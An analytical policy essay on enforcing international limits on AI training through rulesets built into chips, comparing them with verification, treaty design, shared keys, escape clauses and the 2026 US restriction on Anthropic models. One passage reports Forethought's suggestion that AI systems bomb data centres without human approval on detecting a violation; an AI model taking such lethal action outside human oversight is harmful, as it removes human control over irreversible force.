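Aarne and Petrie expect automatically enforced rules to be more stable than rules that are only verified if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause catastrophic damage, by breaking them on a large scale for a very short time. Rivals who detected such a breach would have no time to respond, so the chips would have to prevent it. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought this scenario was implausible. With nearly real-time verification, the state might have to complete the decisive step within a few hours.

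Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how the time available could shrink that far. It recommends that the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". The two countries would hold back improvements in AI software but keep building more chips, partly because extra computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

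*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, compares these chips to fuel piling up beside a fire. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These extrapolations are speculative, but if they are roughly right, a breach lasting hours or days could be enough to win. A state that feared such a breach would also have reason to strike first.

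Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguished a forbidden computation from a permitted one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore calls for technology that monitors computations as they run and ideally stops those that break the rules.

The time to respond can also run out more gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would catch the leader in 12 months. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries would stay the same throughout the pause.

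In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a breakout that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Secretly advancing does not pay if the chance of timely detection, *q*, satisfies

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

A chance of about 32% of detecting a breach is enough. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to find breaches faster to maintain that chance. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the pause workable for almost 32 months, and doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the start.

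Countries with similar capabilities have even less time. If their capabilities are equal and a 12-month lead would be decisive, the pause is workable for about 12 months. If a six-month lead would be decisive, the pause cannot start.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The dates also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the same model, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final stage of AI development first.

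Gan does not model a ruleset, but two of the results are relevant to rulesets. The first is that deterrence requires much less monitoring than prevention. A 32% chance of detection discourages a government that calculates carefully, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Chips that reliably blocked the work could prevent breakouts that monitoring would only discourage.

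The second result favours verification. If the leader needs one month to restart after detecting a breach, the pause is workable for about 15 months instead of 19, and if it needs two months, for about 11. A ruleset that rivals could not lift quickly would cause the same kind of delay. The rivals might still be better off with the ruleset if the escaping state could free only a few of its chips and so advanced slowly.

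### Whether rivals would respond

Aarne and Petrie assume that a state always abandons the limits once it detects a breach, because they treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, which leaves the state with nothing more to lose by racing. They acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI.

If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in Aarne and Petrie's main example falls from 74% to 61%, because defecting becomes less risky. The other state may also decide not to race. In a version of Gan's model where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause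 is workable only from then until about month 10. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore undermine stability, although it always helps in Aarne and Petrie's model.

Plan A relies on a harsher threat. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, chips built after it would be destroyed, and that each rival would control the kill switches for the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other country.

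Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The United States might already have copied its new models elsewhere, so China would suffer enormous economic damage without catching up. A few days of hesitation could be too long. As one remedy, Forethought suggests having AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation.

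That would automate the punishment, whereas a ruleset automates the limit, so the cap stays in place without anyone having to choose between destroying an economy and letting a rival win. Aarne and Petrie's comparison leaves out this advantage because their model assumes the response will happen. The advantage would matter most where a response was very costly or dangerous.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, argues that it would also be unclear when to respond. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training method broke the agreement. A country that depended less on AI chips might even start the destruction to gain an advantage over its rival. The critique adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. One of the plan's creators replied that they would welcome a better structure,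 and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. A vote on a signed ruleset is one procedure for settling disputes, though two countries that each hold a veto could still deadlock.

Rivals could also respond with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Sabotage would reduce the danger of a one-sided escape, because a state could attack the escaping programme even while its own chips obeyed the cap. But it could also start a war, which Aarne and Petrie count among the catastrophes.

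### More states and smaller breaches

Adding states to the model gives each a smaller chance of winning a race, but it also means more states might defect. If each state had an independent 2% chance of defecting in any year, the chance of at least one defection within ten years would be 33% for two states and 64% for five.

Responses to a breach also become harder to organise. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and puts some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breach on its own and would have to trust China to help. A ruleset would avoid this problem because it would already apply to chips in all three places.

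The least realistic assumption is that any breach ends the agreement. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) finds that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, violated or withdrawn from many arms control treaties over the past 20 years, and have let others expire. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious breach that did not end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Aarne and Petrie recognise that states may refuse an inspection or secretly research ways around the rules without racing openly. A state that had cheated could rebuild some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time.

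An international slowdown may be more likely to decline gradually than to be overtaken by a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's creators, cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. It gives a risk of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the participants or be on course to do so. Both numbers are personal judgements. If they are roughly right, a ruleset has an advantage over verification alone, because the cap would still apply as governments became less cooperative. But the advantage would last only as long as enough governments kept signing renewals and admitting inspectors.

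### Verification now and later

Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification depends on fast detection, and researchers disagree about how close that is. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify detailed rules for computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Their scheme would add special-purpose hardware to data centres and have a jointly checked facility examine confidential records without revealing them. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that their proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would work technically if states adopted it today. It relies on cruder controls, including chip tracking, limits on the size of training runs and bans on some research.

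Either approach could become less effective as AI advances. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make verification much harder, and that its methods would probably not withstand a superintelligent AI. It adds that states may not have time to develop verification tools if they wait for a disaster. Rulesets face the same threats and also depend on guarantee processors, which nobody has built yet.

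Both kinds of agreement are also vulnerable to hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of securing an agreement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips, already difficult at small sites, to fail first as dangerous AI requires less computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power.

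Hidden chips would be more dangerous under a ruleset than under verification alone. A state with a secret stock of older, unrestricted chips could exceed the cap without defeating any protections, while its rivals' newer chips kept enforcing it. Under verification alone, rivals that discovered the stock could immediately use all their chips to respond.

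## Would states be more or less willing to join?

Self-executing votes would probably attract states that expect other members to cheat but have little chance to do so themselves. They would put off states that expect to lose important votes and that, under an ordinary treaty, could quietly weaken the decisions when carrying them out. The leading AI powers, whose membership matters most to an agreement on AI chips, are likely to be among the reluctant states.

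### Ten decisions

Suppose a state expects an agreement to produce ten decisions. Seven would each make it better off by 1 if every member complied, and the other three would each make it worse off by 2. If the votes execute themselves, the state gains 7 − 6, or 1 in total, so joining is barely worthwhile.

Under an ordinary treaty, the state can evade the three decisions it dislikes, which cuts its loss from each to 0.5. But other members also evade decisions, so it gets only a fraction *b* of each benefit. Its total is then 7*b* − 1.5, which is less than the 1 it gets under self-executing votes when *b* is below about 0.36. The state therefore prefers self-executing votes only if other members' evasion would remove more than about 64% of the benefits it hopes for.

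The table adds a second state, which gains from six of the decisions and loses from four.

| Arrangement | First state's total | Second state's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty, *b* = 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Ordinary treaty, *b* = 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary treaty, *b* = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary treaty, *b* = 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Self-executing votes | 1.0 | −2.0 |

When *b* is 0.2, the first state would join only if votes were self-executing. The second state would never accept self-executing votes on these terms, but it would join an ordinary treaty if *b* were above a third.

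The value of *b* depends on how much damage a few cheats can do. Suppose three in ten members dislike each decision and carry out only a quarter of it, while the rest comply fully. Overall compliance is then about 78%. If benefits fall in proportion, *b* is 0.78, and the first state is much better off with the ordinary treaty. But if one of five states breaks a training cap, the cap could lose far more than a fifth of its value, because a single dangerous model might harm everyone. Supporters of a decision may also fail to carry it out. EU governments met about 32% of their commitments to relocate asylum seekers, and a *b* of 0.32 would slightly favour self-execution for the first state.

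Some states also find evasion harder than others. If a country's courts and newspapers expose evasion quickly, its government might lose 1 instead of 0.5 from each unwelcome decision. It would then prefer self-executing votes whenever *b* was below 0.57. A state that could not evade at all would prefer them if other members' evasion harmed it at all.

### Officials who dislike breaking promises

The example assumes that evasion does a state little harm, but officials may be reluctant to make promises their country might break. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor tested this in *No False Promises* on 95 senior Americans who averaged 22 years' experience in work related to trade policy. They included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, company executives and people from non-governmental organisations.

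Each participant read about a trade agreement that would benefit its members more if other countries also joined and complied. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that an independent mechanism would promptly punish violators by taking away some of the agreement's benefits, and told the rest that the agreement had no formal way to punish violators. Participants then estimated their chance of signing by choosing one of five ranges. They estimated it again after learning that their own country had a 50% chance of being unable to meet its obligations.

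*How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2015), an earlier version of the article, contains the full set of answers.

| Stated chance of signing | Participants before hearing of the risk | Participants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 13% |
| 21–40% | 3% | 23% |
| 41–60% | 27% | 26% |
| 61–80% | 47% | 28% |
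| 81–100% | 17% | 9% |

On average, the risk of default lowered the chance of signing by about 15 percentage points. The drop was only about 3 points larger when the treaty had formal enforcement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fear of official punishment therefore does not seem to explain most of the reluctance to sign.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that participants worried about their country's reputation and how others would treat it later. Participants who were more willing to wait an extra month for a larger cash prize also reacted more strongly to the risk of default. This fits the explanation, since much of the harm from a bad reputation comes later. But the researchers had reminded all participants that a default could hurt the country's credibility, which may have strengthened that concern.

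With only 95 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The results in the 2015 version are compatible with enforcement making the drop anywhere from about 5 points smaller to about 12 points larger.

In this experiment, enforcement meant a penalty after a country broke its promise, so the risk of default stayed at 50%. Chips that applied a training cap themselves would remove much of that risk. If officials mainly dislike making promises their country may break, self-execution could make them more willing to sign.

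However, the pressures to default would still exist. A country that would have broken the treaty during a financial crisis or a security emergency would instead have to comply, even if doing so caused it great harm. Some officials might prefer a 50% chance of an embarrassing breach to a 50% chance of having no way out. The experiment did not offer that choice. Hafner-Burton and colleagues drafted a version with automatic enforcement, but dropped it because officials who tried it thought it implausible for any foreseeable trade agreement. A country could still default on duties that chips cannot perform, such as admitting inspectors.

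Enforcement can attract members by reassuring each state that the others will comply. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) found in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* that enforcement made American elites more likely to join an agreement at first. This corresponds to the benefit of raising *b* in the ten-decision example.

Some governments join agreements without a realistic plan to comply. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, although it had no politically workable way to make the deep emissions cuts it required. The EU joined the WTO even though its ban on hormone-treated beef probably violated the new rules. Both would have had more reason to stay out if membership had automatically put the rules into effect.

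### Do stricter treaties attract fewer members?

Treaty records give mixed evidence on whether governments avoid strict agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They then estimated how an agreement's design affected that number, controlling for its age and subject.

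| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, within the range of chance |
| Enforcement | +6%, within the range of chance |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

These results suggest that governments worry more about what a treaty demands than about how it enforces those demands. A cap in FLOP is a specific numerical target, so it might discourage some states no matter how the agreement enforced it. But the estimate for enforcement is imprecise and is compatible with anything from 22% fewer ratifications to 44% more.

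Bernauer and colleagues also recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and could not measure how strong they were. They acknowledge that many of these provisions may exist mainly on paper, in which case governments had little reason to fear them. None of the provisions came close to a ruleset that blocks violations by itself.

Selection effects make the evidence harder to interpret. Governments may agree to strict enforcement only when they already expect to comply, and negotiations over the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. Treaties with enforcement could therefore attract many members even if enforcement discourages governments from joining. The very large figure for assistance to developing countries may partly reflect the kinds of treaty that offer it, such as the widely ratified agreements on climate and the ozone layer.

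Two members of the same research team, Spilker and Koubi, later found stronger evidence of a deterrent effect when they examined the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. They found that "hard" treaties, a category based partly on dispute-resolution procedures, discourage ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so a president who wanted to join a ruleset-based agreement might not be able to.

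The number of ratifications is also a poor guide to whether the most important countries join. An agreement on AI chips could attract 150 members and still fail if the United States or China stayed out.

### Leaders, laggards and chipmakers

A country with a large lead in AI would usually have the most to lose from new limits. Reinsberg expects powerful states to avoid self-executing contracts or use them only for shallow commitments, because these states give up the most freedom when they accept binding obligations. A leader might still join a chip agreement if it thought an AI race was dangerous enough, though it would want a veto if it expected to lose many votes.

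Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise a leading state could make. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent any country from getting too far ahead, for example by capping computing power or sharing access to the best models. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing as long as it did not threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

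Leading states would much prefer to guarantee other states' sovereignty than to accept a cap on training, which would require them to give up more. But other states would have great difficulty checking that guarantee, because new technology could threaten a nuclear deterrent in ways nobody had foreseen. A cap on training is easier to write into a ruleset.

Lagging states have more reason to want a promise enforced by chips, because a leader could abandon an ordinary promise once it was far ahead. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country may have less bargaining power the further it falls behind, so it may prefer to seek a balance-of-power guarantee early.

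A cap could also discourage lagging states from joining. If it applied only to new training runs, the leading state could keep any larger models it had already trained. India has long objected to a similar inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires other members to go without nuclear weapons.

The risk of a one-sided escape would worry both leading and lagging states, and Aarne and Petrie think it could make a ruleset unacceptable to many key states.

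Countries that make chips could join with less risk because they could later leave by producing unrestricted ones. But no country currently has the full supply chain for frontier chips, so most producers would need partners to leave. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately spread production so that no state or bloc could make these chips alone. This would reassure the other members, but a country that hoped to become self-sufficient would have to give up the option of leaving by making its own chips.

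Chip producers would also have commercial concerns. Their factories would have to admit foreign inspectors, and customers might switch to buying unrestricted chips from a supplier outside the agreement.

A country with few AI chips would give up much less by accepting a training cap, and might gain protection from other countries' mistakes. A ruleset-based agreement could also give it access to AI technology and some say over its development. Votes would still affect its companies if they rented computing power abroad. The environmental treaties suggest that such countries might be more willing to join if members offered assistance, which could include cheap access to chips or approved AI models. These countries would bring few restricted chips into the system, but their membership would leave fewer places to hide unrestricted ones.

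### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

Any state that buys chips with guarantee processors would have to trust that foreigners could not control the chips in ways it had not agreed to. China raised a similar concern on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits.

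The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that there was one. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any such control.

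China had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, including its wish to help domestic suppliers such as Huawei, so the complaint may have served its industrial policy as well as its security. The complaint still suggests that even the prospect of remote control can make a chip politically suspect, because the regulator acted before Congress had required any such function.

A guarantee processor would openly include a way to stop the chip. China might find this more acceptable than a secret mechanism if its engineers helped design the processor and its government held a key. It might also conclude that a chip with no such mechanism is safest.

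### Europe and the June 2026 order

Europe's experience in 2026 involved AI models instead of chips. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The Decoder reported that Anthropic complied by shutting the models down worldwide.

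On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls and that the company was restoring global access to Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

In the European Commission's cautious first response, a spokesman agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). She also said the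 episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

Many Europeans reacted more strongly. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In the accompanying note, the Council calls the order the "kill switch" that people had warned about, but considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software unlikely. Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians from rival parties, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France, called for greater independence in AI.

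Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Moving the company's servers to Europe would not have been enough to avoid the June order, because it depended on users' nationality. According to Adshead's *Data dive* (2026), the EU and the United Kingdom also introduced a wave of measures to strengthen their own technology industries.

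Some observers thought the talk of a kill switch was mistaken. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about "jailbreaking" (getting around a model's safeguards) or may have been a disproportionate response. He does not see it as a deliberate attack on allies. Reiners calls European fears overblown, because the US government has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down its most profitable companies' services.

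Even if they are right about the motive, the order showed that European users could lose access to a model overnight without their governments having any say. The EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, according to The Next Web.

The disagreement had not ended by October. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, had made guaranteed access to American technology his first request at the Pax Silica signing, but he did not get it. The United States and Europe had also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in June. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, has since dismissed Europe's hopes of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada were considering closer cooperation to increase their bargaining power, and that Europeans might turn to cheaper Chinese models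 whose weights anyone can download.

According to The Decoder, some European researchers want heavy joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Holding a key to the world's AI chips would fit the second approach, since Europe would still rely on foreign technology but would have some control over the rules governing it.

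### Would shared keys ease these fears?

Shared keys could stop any one government from changing the rules alone, but they would not always stop one government from shutting down the chips. The table shows who could act against Europe's wishes if Europe were one of five approvers and rulesets expired every three months.

| Arrangement | Who could tighten the rules | Who could force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
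| One foreign government holds the only key | That government | That government |
| All five must sign new rules, and there is no separate extension | Nobody | Any one of the other four |
| All five must sign new rules, but three can extend the old ones | Nobody | Any three of the other four |
| Four must sign new rules, but three can extend the old ones | The other four together | Any three of the other four |

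Requiring all five signatures may be less safe for Europe than it sounds. Without a separate extension, it would give the United States, and China if it held a key, a more powerful kill switch than the June order, which affected two models from one company.

A government that forced a lockdown would also disable its own compliant chips. That should discourage it, but may not be enough in a crisis. After the June order, Anthropic shut the models down worldwide, so American users lost access too, yet the restrictions still lasted more than two weeks.

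Aarne and Petrie describe a licence that any one of several major states could sign to keep a device running. The device would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect Europe from a hostile majority, but it would also let one friendly government protect a country that was breaking the agreement.

Shared keys would do less to settle China's concern about backdoors, because a chip could check all five signatures correctly and still have a secret function that one government controlled. Aarne and Petrie mention longstanding speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival countries could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice to one another. This should make backdoors harder to hide, although experts can check a device's physical defences less reliably than its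 software.

If rivals could not cooperate even that much, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Neither side could then secretly loosen the rules through a backdoor in its own processor. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie hope the extra hardware would be affordable, perhaps raising the cost of security from 5% to 10%.

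However, this design could create another kill switch. Either side might build its processor to give a different output on command, which would make the device lock down. The design would therefore protect better against secret cheating than against sabotage.

Shared keys would not have prevented the June order either, because the US government told an American company whom it could serve rather than changing what European chips could run. The government could do this again even if every chip in Europe had a jointly controlled ruleset. It could also stop sales of new chips to Europe.

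Aarne and Petrie describe a possible remedy in which a developer sends an existing model to another country's chips in a form that prevents anyone from copying its weights or removing its safeguards. The recipient could use the model privately, and the sender could not take it back. This would give Europe lasting access to that model, though not to later ones. The US government would have to give up the kind of control it used in June.

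A key would also give Europe influence over American data centres, especially if every approver had to sign each renewal. If Washington cut off access to another model, Europe could refuse to sign until access returned. That would reassure Europeans but give the United States another reason not to join. Reiners thinks Washington wants its allies to depend on American technology and wants to remain free to exploit that dependence.

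Commercial pressure might make the United States more willing to share control. Reiners notes that Washington relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it feared Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei. It might accept shared keys for a similar reason if enough countries refused to buy chips that it alone could control.

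## Can room for dissent be built into the system?

Designers could write some room for dissent into the rules on the chips. An outvoted state might get extra time, buy a temporary exemption or fall back on a guaranteed minimum of computing. Trade agreements have long contained similar rights, and some evidence suggests that these rights help governments join and stay. They would be harder to adapt to AI chips, because a state could train a model during even a short exemption and still have it afterward. They would also give governments little of the deniability that makes quiet noncompliance politically useful.

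### A right to break the rules at a price

An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation without violating the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments that want others to keep their promises would still agree to one. In their model, two countries first bargain over what a government must give up to suspend a trade agreement, then repeatedly set their trade barriers. In each period, a shock such as a surge of imports changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but nobody can foresee how much it will face later.

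Under an escape clause with a penalty, *k*, a government keeps its obligations when it would gain less than *k* by breaking them. When it would gain more, it accepts the penalty, raises its trade barriers for that period and then returns to the agreement. If the penalty were *K*, the government would do equally well by using the clause or by abandoning the agreement for good. If *k* is above *K*, no government uses the clause, and a severe enough shock ends the agreement.

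Suppose an agreement is worth 2 a year to a government that values each year five-sixths as much as the year before (δ = 5/6). The agreement's future years are then worth 10 in total. Breaking the agreement would gain the government 1 in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis.

| Price of suspending | In an ordinary year | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Suspends its obligations | Suspends its obligations |
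| 4 | Complies | Pays, suspends and returns |
| 12 | Complies | Leaves for good |
| No escape clause | Complies | Leaves for good |

Without a clause that lets governments suspend the agreement, it would survive the crisis only if δ, the weight they give to the future, were above about 0.91. With the clause, even quite impatient governments can cooperate if the price of using it is low enough. If the price is very low, everyone still stays in the agreement, but they would suspend it so often that it would achieve little.

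In this model, a government pays openly to preserve its reputation. An international body only has to confirm the payment, and no outside authority has to collect it. Rosendorff and Milner also answer Fearon's worry that lasting agreements make governments bargain harder. A government has less to lose from conceding a term at the start if it can suspend that term later when it hurts.

An escape clause must require governments to give something up when they use it, because their partners cannot see how much pressure they face. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, find that a clause without this requirement would be worthless, since every government would always claim to be in a crisis. As remedies, they consider side payments and a waiting period before a government can use the clause again.

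The record of the GATT suggests that governments use exemptions less often when the penalties are heavier. Its main escape clause entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which carried lighter penalties, more than 2,000 times after 1970. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) found that states with their own anti-dumping laws, which let them use these duties, were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. The estimates account for the greater likelihood that states planning to join will adopt such laws.

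Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses, though many let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from voters and companies over weapons than over trade. A cap on AI training would resemble trade here, because it would restrict rich companies with many investors and customers. But it would resemble arms control in that suspending it could have lasting effects. Restoring a suspended tariff limit undoes most of the effect of the suspension, whereas a government that suspended a training cap would still have the new model after restoring the cap. The price of an exemption would have to reflect that lasting gain, or the exemption would have to limit what the state could do with the model.

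### More time, and a way to object

The easiest concession to program is a delay between signing and effect. The signed file can contain the old cap, the new cap and the date on which the chips switch. The delay would openly give an outvoted government some of the time it might otherwise have gained by stalling. Its developers could finish their runs, but they could also rush to start new ones. The 66,000 chips that could complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 44 days could complete four in six months. Delay also holds up urgent repairs, as Compound's users discovered, so states might apply it only to contested updates and let unanimous ones take effect at once.

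A right to object would tie the delay to how strongly a state opposed an update. Each approver might have two objections a year, and each objection would keep that state's data centres under the old rules for another 60 days while the governments talked again. The limit would make an objection a better sign of strong opposition, because a state that used one on a minor update would have one fewer for later. But during those 60 days the objector would be the only state able to train above the new cap, and that is enough time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same 66,000 chips. Postponing the update everywhere would remove that advantage, but it would also let one state delay a safety measure for all of them.

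Objections work on chips only if the owner wants the chip to receive them. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner controls what information reaches a device and can therefore block any instruction to stop. Operators in the objecting state would load a file that gave them 60 more days, but not another state's objection to their own exemption. If other states were entitled to oppose an exemption, it would therefore have to require their signatures in advance.

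States could also let a contested rule lapse while the rest of the ruleset continued. The four states that lowered the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP might have to vote for it again after a year, or the cap would return to 10²⁶. An extension signed by three states would prolong everything except the lower cap. The outvoted state would then need to win over only one of the four, instead of the three it would need under a permanent rule. But developers could prepare for the date when the lower cap might end, and the states would have the same argument every year.

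An emergency suspension would let a state switch off a rule immediately for, say, three days. This would be little help to a state trying to exceed a training cap with a modest number of chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, a tenth of the lower cap. A million chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, so a suspension that covered a whole country would be dangerous.

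Suspending a rule would be more useful when a faulty update stopped ordinary services. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the opposite problem, how officials could halt an AI system during an incident, but some of its advice carries over. Officials need to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive remedy and who controls that remedy. A kill switch can cut off one chip or an entire data centre. Similarly, a suspension could cover one faulty rule on a hospital's chips instead of the country's whole ruleset, if the designers had made it possible to suspend rules separately.

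### One exemption, from request to expiry

An exemption that needs four signatures is available only if the majority chooses to grant it. For an exemption to work like an escape clause, a state must be able to use it without the others' approval, within limits that every ruleset already contains.

Suppose each of the five states may exceed the cap once every two years, for one run of up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 30 days and on no more than 40,000 chips that it names in advance. Those chips must then stand idle for twice as long as the run took. The inspectorate must countersign, but only to confirm that the state has not used its exemption in the past two years.

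The fifth state needs the full 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to repair a hospital AI model that attackers can take over.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 May | The government signs a request that lists 40,000 chips and the data centres where the new model will run. |
| 5 May | The inspectorate checks its records and countersigns. Inspectors travel to the site. |
| 6 May | Operators load the exemption. The guarantee processors apply the higher cap only to a run in which every chip is on the list. |
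| 28 May | The run finishes after about 22 days. The processors encrypt the model so that only chips in the listed data centres can run it. |
| 28 May | The 40,000 chips begin 44 days of idleness. |
| 5 June | The exemption expires. The state could not start another run even if it had used only part of its allowance. |
| 30 June | The ruleset expires. Its replacement carries over the remaining idle days. |
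| 11 July | The chips return to normal work under the 10²⁵ cap. |

If an hour on one chip is worth $2, the idle time costs about $84 million. A government with hospitals under attack would probably pay that. A leading AI company might also pay it if it expected to make much more by selling a model three times over the cap, so the price alone would not stop routine use.

The restriction on where the model can run does more to discourage false claims of an emergency. It barely hinders a hospital in a real emergency but removes most of the profit from a commercial model. Bagwell and Staiger describe a similar rule for trade, under which a government that uses the escape clause must charge exactly the higher tariff. A government under heavy pressure wants a tariff that high anyway, while one that is exaggerating the pressure does not.

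The two-year wait also has a precedent in WTO rules on emergency protection for an industry. According to a US government trade guide, *WTO Safeguards Agreement*, a government that has protected an industry this way must wait before protecting it again. The protection normally lasts no more than four years, though the government may extend it to eight. The government must relax the protection gradually and compensate its trading partners for any period beyond three years.

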